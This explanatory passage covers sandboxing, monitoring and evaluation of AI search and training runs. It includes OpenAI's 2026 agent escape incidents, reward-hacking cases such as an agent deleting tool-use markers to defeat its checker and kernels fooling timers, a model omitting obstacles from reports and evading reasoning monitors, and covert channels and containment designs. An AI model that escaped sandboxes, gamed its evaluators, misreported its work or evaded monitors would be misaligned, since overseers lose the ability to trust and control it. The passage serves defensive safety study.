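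OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model. It paused other frontier training for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Establishing the full extent of the harm may take longer than these detection times suggest. By 23 October, OpenAI's continuing review of its models' activity had led it to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

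### Requiring more than one failure

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a new rule for the company's research environments. Taking over a single run or supporting service must not be enough for an attacker to reach the internet or another internal network without authorisation. OpenAI also requires stronger isolation for code written by models and for other software that a model's output could compromise.

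The package service would not have met this rule in July. OpenAI had only begun to implement the new requirements by August, and the September breach showed that a single misconfiguration could still give a model some internet access. The two independent blocks that OpenAI added afterwards apply the same principle. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident extends it to detection and mitigation, since a flaw that lets an agent escape should not also disable the system that detects the escape.

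An operator can test the rule by assuming that one safeguard has failed. For example, the tester gets full control of the package service and tries to reach an outside server from there. With twelve connected services, this takes twelve tests, and testing every pair would take another 66. Pairs matter because the July agents combined several flaws, so a boundary that withstands any single failure may still not stop a capable attacker.

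OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its own strongest models for much of this testing, known as red-teaming, in which an organisation deliberately tries to break through its own defences. According to Diario TI, the models worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure, with access to code and configuration details. Their goals included reaching an outside server and crossing internal security boundaries. The models found weaknesses in isolation software, as well as those in connected services mentioned earlier, and OpenAI made repairs and tightened its network rules in response.

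Keeping software up to date would not have fixed all of these weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the maintainers of one widely used component had corrected an error in its source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security flaw. They hadn't released a new version, so the latest release still had the flaw.

Red-teaming can show that flaws exist but not how many remain, though comparing the findings of two independent teams can give a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, 10 of which the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 may be about half of all flaws, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about 5 may remain. The estimate will usually be too low if some flaws are much harder to find than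 others, or if both teams use the same model and tend to find the same flaws. A model more capable than both teams might also find flaws that neither could.

On 22 October, two outside testers, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the testers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

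### Deciding when to stop a run

Stopping a sorting routine is simple, because the evaluator can end every run at its time limit. A training run may last for weeks, and an unnecessary pause is expensive, so people may hesitate to stop it after an alert. Under OpenAI's August rules, monitoring alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

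This makes pausing the default, which is reasonable if a breach costs much more than a pause. If a pause costs $50,000 and a breach that continues costs $5 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. If the teams needed proof of a breach, they might let the run continue at a 50% chance, with an expected loss of $2.5 million.

Harm may continue until the run stops, so the total delay includes the time taken to detect the problem, decide what to do and shut down the run. A model that sent one unauthorised message a second would send 900 in the 15 minutes before an alert. If the run then continued for another two and a half hours, as in September, the total would reach 9,900. If the September alert counted as a likely violation of a critical boundary, OpenAI's rule required the run to be paused about two hours before staff cancelled it.

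A drill can reveal a broken stop mechanism before anyone needs to use it. The operator starts a harmless run that deliberately sets off an alert, then measures how long every process takes to end. Some drills should happen at night, because a 30-minute deadline may be missed if the only person who can stop the run is asleep.

Another safeguard is to let a run's permission expire every ten minutes unless the monitoring system renews it. If the monitoring system crashes, the run stops within ten minutes. The program that enforces the expiry has to be outside the model's control.

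OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Suspicious cases go to more capable automated reviewers, which examine the model's reasoning and use of tools. In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools when the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, but says it varies substantially between workloads.

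OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the new system to see whether it would have made a difference in July. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left enough time to stop the evaluation, if the stop had worked.

The replay is a favourable test, however. OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors for a retrospective review. If the replay used the same improvements, it doesn't show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar breach. The September result is stronger evidence because it came from a live run, but it is only one case. Both detection times are OpenAI's own figures. The vulnerability that METR and Redwood found is another reason for caution, because detection times don't account for actions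 that never reach the monitors.

### Safety cases for training runs

Tests of the boundary, the monitoring and the stop each provide evidence about one part of the system. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

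Arguing that a training run meets the condition of bounded damage requires showing that its worst outcome is known and tolerable. The table breaks this down into claims that an operator could test and lists events from 2026 that contradicted each claim.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox has the intended settings | A check from inside at the start of every run | Misconfigurations gave models internet access at Anthropic and OpenAI |
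| One failure does not open a route out | Tests that begin with one service already compromised | A single misconfiguration was enough in September |
| Monitors cover the whole run | Staged breaches that the monitors' developers have not seen | OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the July evaluations |
| Staff can stop the run in time | Timed drills | The automatic stop failed in September |
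| A breach can do only limited harm | A list of everything an escaped model could reach | The July agents reached several outside companies |
| Staff have understood earlier incidents | A written investigation and tests of the repairs | Signs from late May did not lead to an effective response |

The argument holds only if all six claims are true. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is about 74%, so a case can look convincing at every step and still be too weak overall. The claim about limited harm is the most valuable, because it could keep the damage acceptable even if some of the others are false. It is also the hardest to support once a model can reach the internet.

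OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour nobody has seen before. Evidence that a sandbox held one model may therefore not apply to the next, so a safety case should state which changes would invalidate it. These might include a more capable model, a new tool or a new network connection.

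It also matters who judges the case. The developer has most of the evidence but loses time and money if the case is rejected. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. An outside reviewer would be more independent but would need enough access to run the tests again. METR and Redwood's investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but had to return twice because the data they first received was too limited.

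## Scoring, rejecting and releasing candidates

A run can stay inside its boundary and still lead to harm, because the search may then accept a candidate that only appears good. A bad candidate can get a good score by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. Repeating a test exposes most lucky results, but an exploit produces the same false score every time. Researchers use the term reward hacking for exploits that raise the score without accomplishing the intended task.

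### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searches for faster kernels, the pieces of code that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's graphics processors. LLMs translated operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into kernels and then repeatedly rewrote the kernels. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed the kernel. Sakana AI reported kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations.

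Within about a day, programmers outside Sakana AI ran some of the published kernels and found that one with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was slower than PyTorch. The company acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It then repaired the evaluator and revised its claims.

*Kevin* (2025), which presents an LLM trained to write kernels, describes a flaw of this kind in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. A kernel could compute only part of the output and still pass because, as in the earlier example, an answer was left over in the GPU's memory. Kevin's developers fixed this by running the candidate before the trusted PyTorch version.

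Sakana AI later helped build a stricter benchmark. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), that work uncovered kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some returned stored outputs for particular inputs. Others relied on assumptions about a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Kernels could also pass on the tested data sizes but fail, without an error message, on other sizes they were supposed to handle.

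### Separating the evaluator from the candidate

A candidate should not be able to change anything that determines its score, including the scoring code, the clock, the correct answers and the record of the run. This is hard to guarantee when the candidate and the evaluator run inside the same program and share its memory. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes kernels that interfered with the evaluator's timing and appeared to run 18 times as fast, although the computation was no faster. Its developers warn that people often have to inspect the code carefully to detect such exploits.

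Running the candidate in its own process is safer. The evaluator sends it an input, times it with a clock the candidate can't access, and treats the output as untrusted data. The timing is inaccurate for a kernel that takes 20 microseconds, because passing messages between processes may take longer than the kernel itself. The evaluator can instead time 10,000 runs together, which take 0.2 seconds. It should use a different input for each run, so the candidate can't save one answer and return it repeatedly.

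The candidate shouldn't be able to read the tests, because it could then store the answers. Hidden tests should include inputs that differ from the visible ones in ways that matter, such as longer lists or different data sizes. *Kernel Contracts* proposes formal specifications that require tests on sizes the candidate has not seen, but acknowledges that these would not eliminate reward hacking.

Hidden tests need correct answers, which often come from a trusted implementation. In a search for a faster sorting routine, for example, the evaluator can generate random lists and compare each candidate's results with those of the old routine. Comparison is harder for decimal calculations because two correct programs may round differently. The evaluator has to accept small differences, so a candidate can exploit this by calculating less precisely than the task requires.

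Before accepting a winner, the operator can have someone else re-run it on another machine with a separately written evaluator. Re-running the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels with the original evaluator would have reproduced the false scores. The operator can also detect impossible results by comparing them with the limits of the hardware. If a kernel must read 8 gigabytes of data and the processor can read at most 2,000 gigabytes a second, the kernel needs at least 4 milliseconds. A measured time of 1 millisecond must be wrong, even if nobody has found the exploit.

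### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a search whose candidates are coding agents that rewrite their own code. The search starts with one agent, built around an existing LLM that the search doesn't change. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies its test logs, proposes an improvement and implements it in its own code. The new agent then takes a set of programming tests. Agents run in sandboxes with time limits, and they can't change the rules for picking agents or maintaining the archive.

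After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real software-repair tasks had risen from 20% to 50%. The improvement partly carried over to a different set of programming tasks, where the agent scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The search never used those tasks, which is good evidence that the agent didn't merely learn to exploit one evaluator.

A separate experiment was less successful. When its input was very long, the LLM inside the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes reported using a tool when it had not. For example, it wrote that six tests had passed without running any. Zhang and colleagues used the search to try to fix this fault. An agent's code added markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool. If the LLM then imitated a tool in its own text, it tended to copy the markers too, so a checking program searched the LLM's text for them. Each agent's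 score was its average over three tasks, each worth up to 2 points.

One agent scored 1.67 by partly reducing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 by deleting the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to. The checking program could then no longer detect imitated tool use, even if the LLM was still doing it. People discovered this by reading the agent's changes.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program from the agents during self-modification. They report that this type of cheating was more frequent without that precaution, so hiding the program helped but was not enough. The check relied on a record that the agent's own code produced, and the agent could alter that code. If a program outside the agent had run the tools and kept the record, deleting the markers would not have helped the agent.

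### How common exploits are

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write kernels, counted how often these agents exploited its evaluation. Runtime checks and code analysis by an LLM together flagged 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, which the benchmark rejected. Of these, 259 used less precise numbers than the task required, 134 replaced the timing functions, 100 did work where the timer didn't register it, and 67 saved correct results during the correctness check and returned them during the timing.

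Reduced precision is a borderline case, because some users would accept it for more speed. Without the submissions that used it, the share is about 8%. The true share could be higher, since the count includes only exploits that the checks detected. The figures also come from a single field where small differences in measured time matter a lot, so they may not apply to other searches.

### Why a false candidate tends to win

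Suppose a search produces 100,000 candidates, of which 100 inflate their scores, and a check catches each inflated score with 99% probability. On average, the check misses one. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

A cheating candidate that survived the check would make up about 0.001% of the remaining candidates, so an inspector who examined 1,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. But the search ranks candidates by score, so a surviving cheat comes first if its inflated score is higher than any honest one. Under that condition, the search picks a false winner about 63% of the time, even though only one candidate in 1,000 cheats and the check is 99% reliable.

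A second check, independent of the first and equally reliable, would reduce the chance of a false winner to about 1%. It can be slow and compute-intensive because it only has to work down the ranking until a candidate passes, usually examining one or two. If it shares weaknesses with the first check and catches only half of what the first one missed, the chance of a false winner is still 39%. A separately written evaluator is therefore more useful than a copy of the first.

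Many more cheating candidates would get through at the rate in *SOL-ExecBench*. If 14.5% of the 100,000 candidates cheated, a check that caught 99% of the cheating ones would miss about 145.

### Lucky candidates

Selection favours lucky candidates, much as it favours those that a simulator overrates. Suppose 50 candidates can each answer half of all possible questions correctly, and the evaluator gives each one 100 questions. Their scores will typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points. The highest score will be about 61% on average, but the candidate that earned it will score only about 50% on new questions.

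Gideoni and colleagues observed a similar drop in searches for scaffolds, programs that combine several LLM calls to answer a question. The searches chose scaffolds using questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% on questions from 2025. The 2025 questions may have been harder, but the accuracy of hand-designed scaffolds fell by only about 5%. When the researchers tested the chosen scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, accuracy was lower than first measured during the searches.

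More testing would make the scores more reliable, but Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the typical error to half a percentage point would make testing cost more than 20 times as much as usual. They recommend a small first test for every scaffold and a larger one for those that might be competitive. With this method, simple random sampling found a better scaffold, but that scaffold only matched a hand-designed one that asks the LLM ten times and takes the most frequent answer.

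Partial credit creates a related danger. Google Cloud recommends scoring programs by the share of correctness tests they pass, so that the search can gradually repair a faulty program. These scores are useful for choosing parents, but if speed also earns enough points, a fast routine that sorts 1% of lists wrongly could outrank a slower, correct one. The final decision should require full correctness, whatever the combined score.

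### Seldonian algorithms

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed Seldonian algorithms, which can reject every candidate. The user defines a measure of harm *g* and chooses a probability δ. A candidate *c* is acceptable if *g*(*c*) ≤ 0, and the probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable candidate must be at most δ.

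A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to be acceptable.
3. It uses the second part, which played no role in the choice, to calculate an upper limit on *g*(*c*) that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. It returns the candidate if this limit is 0 or less. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

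The operator of the refund program from the discussion of simulators wants it to pay the wrong customer in at most 1% of requests. The operator sets δ to 5% and keeps 300 past requests for the safety test. If the program handles all 300 correctly, then by the rule of three the upper limit on its error rate is 1%, and the program passes. A single mistake would raise the limit to about 1.6%, so the algorithm would return nothing.

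This test rejects many good programs. A program with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of handling all 300 requests correctly. With 3,000 requests, the test could allow up to 20 mistakes, and the same program would pass about nine times in ten. Operators who want fewer wrong rejections need more data or a looser limit.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach by predicting students' grades without favouring men or women, and by choosing insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. The guarantee covers only the harm the user has defined. It also assumes that future cases resemble the test data, which may not be true if people change how they use the program.

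### Repeated tests on the same data

If the algorithm returns nothing and the operator keeps testing new programs on the same 300 requests, the chance of accepting an unacceptable one can rise above the 5% that the guarantee allows. Suppose the search produces only unacceptable programs, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 programs passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

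A stricter standard can restore the guarantee. If the operator plans 20 tests, limiting the error probability of each to 0.25% keeps the total at most 5%. A program must then handle about 600 requests without a mistake. For 100,000 tests, the requirement rises to only about 1,450 requests, because the chance of passing by luck falls rapidly as the test gets longer.

This correction works only if the search receives no information from a test except that the candidate failed. If later prompts showed which test requests the refund program had mishandled, the LLM could write a special case for each one. After a few rounds, the program might handle all 1,450 test requests correctly without handling new requests any better than before.

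The search can use one set of requests for feedback, while the operator keeps another for the final decision and reveals nothing about it. Using a new final set for each attempt prevents the search from learning the tests, but bad programs can still pass by chance, and the risk of accepting one grows with the number of attempts. If twenty bad programs each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be accepted.

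### Rejected candidates that persist

A rejected candidate can still influence the search. Restoring the machine removes the candidate's files and processes, but the search keeps its own archive of programs and scores.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps every agent that compiles and can still edit code, even if its score is low. This helps the search, because a weak agent can have strong descendants. Two ancestors of the best agent on the software-repair tasks had scored lower than their own parents. A version of the search that always built on the latest agent did worse. But keeping every working agent can also preserve one that cheats, and its high score makes it more likely to become a parent. An archive should therefore keep weak candidates but exclude those that cheat.

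A candidate's exploit can also spread through prompts. The AI CUDA Engineer showed the LLM earlier kernels as examples, so the LLM could have copied an exploit from a kernel with a false speed-up into kernels that didn't descend from it. The LLM can even pick up an exploit from an explanation of why a candidate failed. An exploit can also return in a candidate's descendants, since searches often restore lines that they deleted a few rounds earlier.

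An operator quarantines a suspect candidate by removing it, and everything it may have influenced, from the pool of parents and examples without deleting them. The operator then repairs the evaluator, rescores the quarantined programs and returns those that pass. The cheating program stays outside the search, where people can study it and write a test for its exploit.

To find everything that needs quarantine, the operator has to know which programs influenced which. The lineage record should therefore list every program in each prompt, not just the parent, because the LLM may have copied the exploit from another example. If each program appears in the prompts for three later ones, as many as 120 programs could have picked up the exploit after four rounds (3 + 9 + 27 + 81).

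False scores may also have affected other candidates' standing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that guides its search with a measure for a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. In such a system, one cheating agent could make ancestors that didn't cheat look more promising than they are. After quarantining the cheating agent, the operator would have to recalculate its ancestors' standing.

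Quarantine is harder when the candidate is an AI model in training. Rewarding an exploit changes the model's weights, so the operator can't remove the exploit by deleting lines of code. The operator can restore a copy of the model saved before the first rewarded exploit, but loses the training done since. If the exploit first earned a reward at step 6,000 and the operator discovers it at step 9,000, a third of the training is lost.

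It is easier not to reward exploits at all. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend penalising attempts to exploit the test environment and having both agents and people check the training data. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to hide its intentions from monitors. OpenAI also recommends keeping transcripts of agents' actions in write-once storage so that nobody can alter them later.

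### Gradual release

An accepted candidate will meet conditions that no test included, so operators usually increase its use in steps. For example, a shop might run a limited trial in which a new refund program processes copies of real requests while the old program still makes the payments. The shop can then compare the two programs' decisions without the new program's mistakes affecting any refunds.

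The operator can then give the new program 1% of the requests, or 1,000 a day, which software engineers call a canary release. If a fault sends one refund in 1,000 to the wrong person, full use would cause about 100 wrong payments a day, while the canary release would cause about one. The chance of at least one wrong payment on the first day of the canary release is 63%.

Automatic withdrawal returns all requests to the old program if the new one reaches a set limit. Suppose the new program handles 1,000 requests a day, the old program averages two complaints per 1,000 requests, and the operator withdraws the new program after eight complaints in a day. If the new program is equally good, it will reach this limit about once in 900 days. If it averages ten complaints a day, it has about a 78% chance of reaching the limit on the first day. The new program must not be able to change the limit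 or suppress complaints.

If all goes well, the operator can raise the share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%. Each step has to last long enough to reveal the faults that matter. At the first step, a fault that affects one request in 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of appearing on a given day. A week's trial would also miss a fault that occurs only at the end of the month. Rare but costly faults therefore need a separate cap, such as a maximum refund the program can issue.

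An operator can withdraw a released candidate only if it controls every copy in use. Once other companies have put a faulty sorting routine into their own products, its publisher can only ask them to replace it. If a developer publishes an AI model's weights, people who have downloaded them can keep using the model indefinitely.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's account of 18 November 2026 divides a frontier model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) lists the main protections at each stage. They include classifiers, which detect dangerous requests or actions so that the system can block them, and alignment, which means making the model behave as its developers intend.

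| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for real work outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Outside people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigations afterwards |

During research, OpenAI relies on isolation because it doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. It has also added a system called Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. After an order to stop, the model can produce output for at most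 another 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused.

This makes the stop independent of the code that researchers write for each experiment, which changes too often for a stop built into it to be reliable. The independent stop would have shortened the September breach, when staff took about two and a half hours to cancel the run. But the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to detect a problem and order the stop.

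Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can detect misconduct. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model would behave. External deployment requires further evaluations, and outside organisations also test the most capable models. Staff review alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed.

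The first step of the shop's canary release involves the fewest requests and the least money. OpenAI's internal deployment, which comes before public release, also involves relatively few users, but it gives the model access to the internet, employees' messages, and the company's source code and internal systems. Having few users limits deliberate misuse but does little to limit what a misaligned model could do with that access. For such a model, internal deployment may therefore be more dangerous than public release.

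OpenAI has rejected at least one model before public release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's test report, which found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. However, it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

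Comparing each release with the previous one can hide a gradual decline. If each new model showed some failure 5% more often than the last, and reviewers accepted each increase, the rate would be about 28% higher after five releases. A fixed limit would prevent this. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results harder to interpret. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground.

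Most of the evidence on how these stages work comes from OpenAI itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will get access to unreleased models, training data or monitoring systems, depending on their task. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

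## Whether a sandbox can hold a system that works against it

A system that models its own confinement can search for weaknesses in its sandbox, whereas a faulty program can only find them by accident. Computer scientists first studied this problem with ordinary programs, decades before any AI was capable enough to need confining.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In 1973, Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, published *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, about a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Suppose the program calculates income tax, and its owner wants to know what the customers earn. The customer needs the program to return the tax owed without passing anything to its owner.

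The program could leak a customer's income by writing it to a file that the program's owner can read later, or by hiding it in a message it is supposed to send, such as the bill. Lampson also described covert channels, which can carry information even though nobody intended them for communication. His example was a program's effect on how busy the computer is, which other users may be able to observe.

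People can use covert channels too. In 1966, North Vietnam made Jeremiah Denton, a captured American naval officer, give a televised interview. His captors could choose the questions and hear his answers, but he blinked the word "torture" in Morse code, and American intelligence officers recognised it.

One remedy is to stop the program from keeping data after it runs and calling other programs, but many useful programs need to do both. Lampson also proposed letting the customer decide what goes into each remaining channel. For example, a fixed price prevents the program from sending a message through the bill. A fixed running time prevents it from sending one through delays, but every job then takes as long as the slowest one.

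Closing every covert channel is rarely practical, so the speed of a channel also matters. The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for secure computers accepted channels slower than one bit per second in most settings and classed anything above 100 bits per second as high. At one bit per second, a 128-bit encryption key would leak in about two minutes and a one-terabyte AI model in about 250,000 years.

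In automated search, a candidate's score can carry a message out of the sandbox. Suppose the sorting routines take between 10 and 20 milliseconds and the evaluator records times to the nearest hundredth of a millisecond. Each score then has about 1,000 possible values, or 10 bits, so 250 candidates could carry about 300 characters of text. Rounding to the nearest millisecond would cut this by two-thirds, but the search could no longer distinguish routines whose times differ by less than that. Unlike a sorting routine, a candidate that is an AI agent might have a message to send, if something outside the sandbox could read it.

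### Early work on confining AI

In 2012, two papers considered how to confine an AI far more capable than people. The main worry was that it would persuade someone to release it. Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classified kinds of communication by how much information they let through and looked for questions that would be safe to ask. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes one of his proposals, which limits the AI to a few yes-or-no answers and shuffles them securely before anyone reads them. Without the shuffling, 20 answers could convey any of about a million messages.

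Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, studied an "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act but could still be dangerous, because people act on its answers.

Other writers doubted that confinement could work at all. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge called it "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Babcock and colleagues agree that confinement is not a permanent solution, but they want to use it while developers are still testing an AI for more robust kinds of safety, such as having learned what people value or being willing to let people correct it. Developers are unlikely to get these right the first time, so they need a confined setting in which to find the mistakes.

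Such an AI could work against its sandbox without any hostility. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a hypothetical, very capable system trained to get high scores in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and so set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits. A system that learned to do this might then find a flaw in the software running the game that allowed an even higher score. Exploiting that flaw would let it run code on the computer itself. The system would use these flaws as it uses jumping, as part of playing the game for a high score.

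This makes testing hazardous, because the tests that would reveal whether a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe.

### Babcock and colleagues' requirements

The 2016 paper lists six requirements for a containment system for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks about as well as a person.

| Requirement | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Block unintended inputs and outputs | Using the internet, sending radio signals, or reading deleted files left on a disk |
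| Protect logs and debugging data | Showing developers a false picture of what the system is doing |
| Provide reliable tripwires (checks that stop the system if something looks wrong) | Removing the checks, or studying them in order to avoid them |
| Make runs reproducible | Suspicious behaviour that nobody can repeat and examine |
| Allow a secure reset | Changes that survive in the hardware's built-in software after a test |
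| Keep tests separate | Passing information between experiments |

Babcock and colleagues found no software that met all six requirements. An air gap helps mainly with the first, because disconnecting a computer doesn't stop an AI from altering the test results or the hardware. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke the requirement to keep tests separate by building a message board in the package service. That requirement had seemed rather theoretical when Babcock and colleagues were writing.

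Stricter containment usually makes research harder, so Babcock and colleagues divide the methods by how much they hinder it. Light containment, which includes virtual machines and firewalls, is about as easy to adopt as a software library. Medium containment slows the work noticeably, for example by using specialised hardware or by preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment, such as allowing the AI to give only yes-or-no answers, severely limits what it can be used for. They expect competitive developers to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind.

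Containment methods can also fail because they annoy the researchers who use them. The 2017 guidelines warn that researchers might disable an essential protection to get around a limitation, or ignore a tripwire that seems to raise false alarms.

The guidelines' advice to keep an AI away from books on psychology, negotiation and computer security is out of date, because developers now train LLMs on huge collections of public text that cover all three. Operators can still hide the details of a particular sandbox.

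The advice on tripwires has held up better. A technical tripwire detects events such as code running in the wrong place, while a semantic tripwire checks the content of the AI's plans, for example for signs that it intends to deceive. In 2017, it was too early to design semantic tripwires because nobody knew what algorithms a future AI would use. OpenAI's monitors, which check its models' reasoning, are now an example of semantic tripwires.

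### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a computer built to confine a dangerous AI model. On an ordinary computer, a virtual machine and its hypervisor share a processor, and the hypervisor's work can leave traces that the virtual machine may be able to detect. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores and separate memory, with no wiring from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model's cores, inspect or change their contents, and cut their power.

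To use a network, a disk or a graphics processor, the model has to put a request in a shared area of memory. The hypervisor examines the request, carries it out if it is reasonable, and returns the result. The hardware also stops the model from adding new executable code on its own cores, so it can't rewrite itself.

Guillotine has six levels of isolation. The first, standard, lets the model use its approved connections. The second, probation, restricts those connections or logs them more closely. The third cuts all connections but leaves the model powered so that administrators can examine it. The fourth turns everything off and physically disconnects the cables. The fifth damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the equipment, for instance by fire or flooding.

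Seven administrators control the isolation level. Any three can make it stricter, but relaxing it takes five. A model that persuaded four of them still couldn't get its isolation relaxed, and the other three could tighten it. If the model had an independent 10% chance of persuading each administrator, it would persuade five or more about once in 5,700 attempts. But an argument that works on one administrator may well work on the others, so the protection could be much weaker than that figure suggests.

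Guillotine also shuts down if the hypervisor and the administrators' control machine lose contact, so cutting the link between them doesn't free the model.

Mickens and colleagues report no working version of their design. Some parts have precedents, including small hypervisors that other researchers have mathematically proved free of certain kinds of error. But the design needs new processors and relies on a detector that recognises malicious behaviour. Mickens and colleagues suggest several existing methods for the detector but otherwise leave its workings unspecified. They also want laws that require potentially dangerous models to run on such machines.

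Guillotine is air-gapped only at its stricter levels, although the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, which Mickens directs, describes it as air-gapped. At the standard level, the model can use a network through the hypervisor.

The design would also need changes for automated search. It covers models that have finished training, but OpenAI's September breach happened during training. An agent that writes programs would have to run them on another machine, since it can't add code to its own cores. Guillotine hypervisors block direct connections to one another to stop models from collaborating, but the July agents communicated through a shared service. The hypervisor would have to detect such messages among ordinary requests for software.

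### The case for relying on containment

An operator who relies on a sandbox alone to prevent harm is assuming four things:

1. Every effect the system has on the outside world passes through the boundary.
2. The boundary has no flaw that the system can find.
3. The people who read the system's output are not a way out.
4. The output is harmless when people use it.

If all four are true, the system can't do harm outside the sandbox, whatever it is trying to do, but each is open to serious doubt.

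### Effects that bypass the boundary

Covert channels are the classic objection to the first premise, because nobody can list every physical effect a computer has. Thompson's evolved circuit depended on cells with no connected path to its output, though no one had designed it to send messages. But covert channels are usually slow and need a receiver.

Connections that operators leave open on purpose, such as the one to the package service in July, have caused more trouble so far. Limiting a connection to a single service may not be enough. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of an agent whose permissions specified that it could call a gym's booking service, but not whose reservations it could act on.

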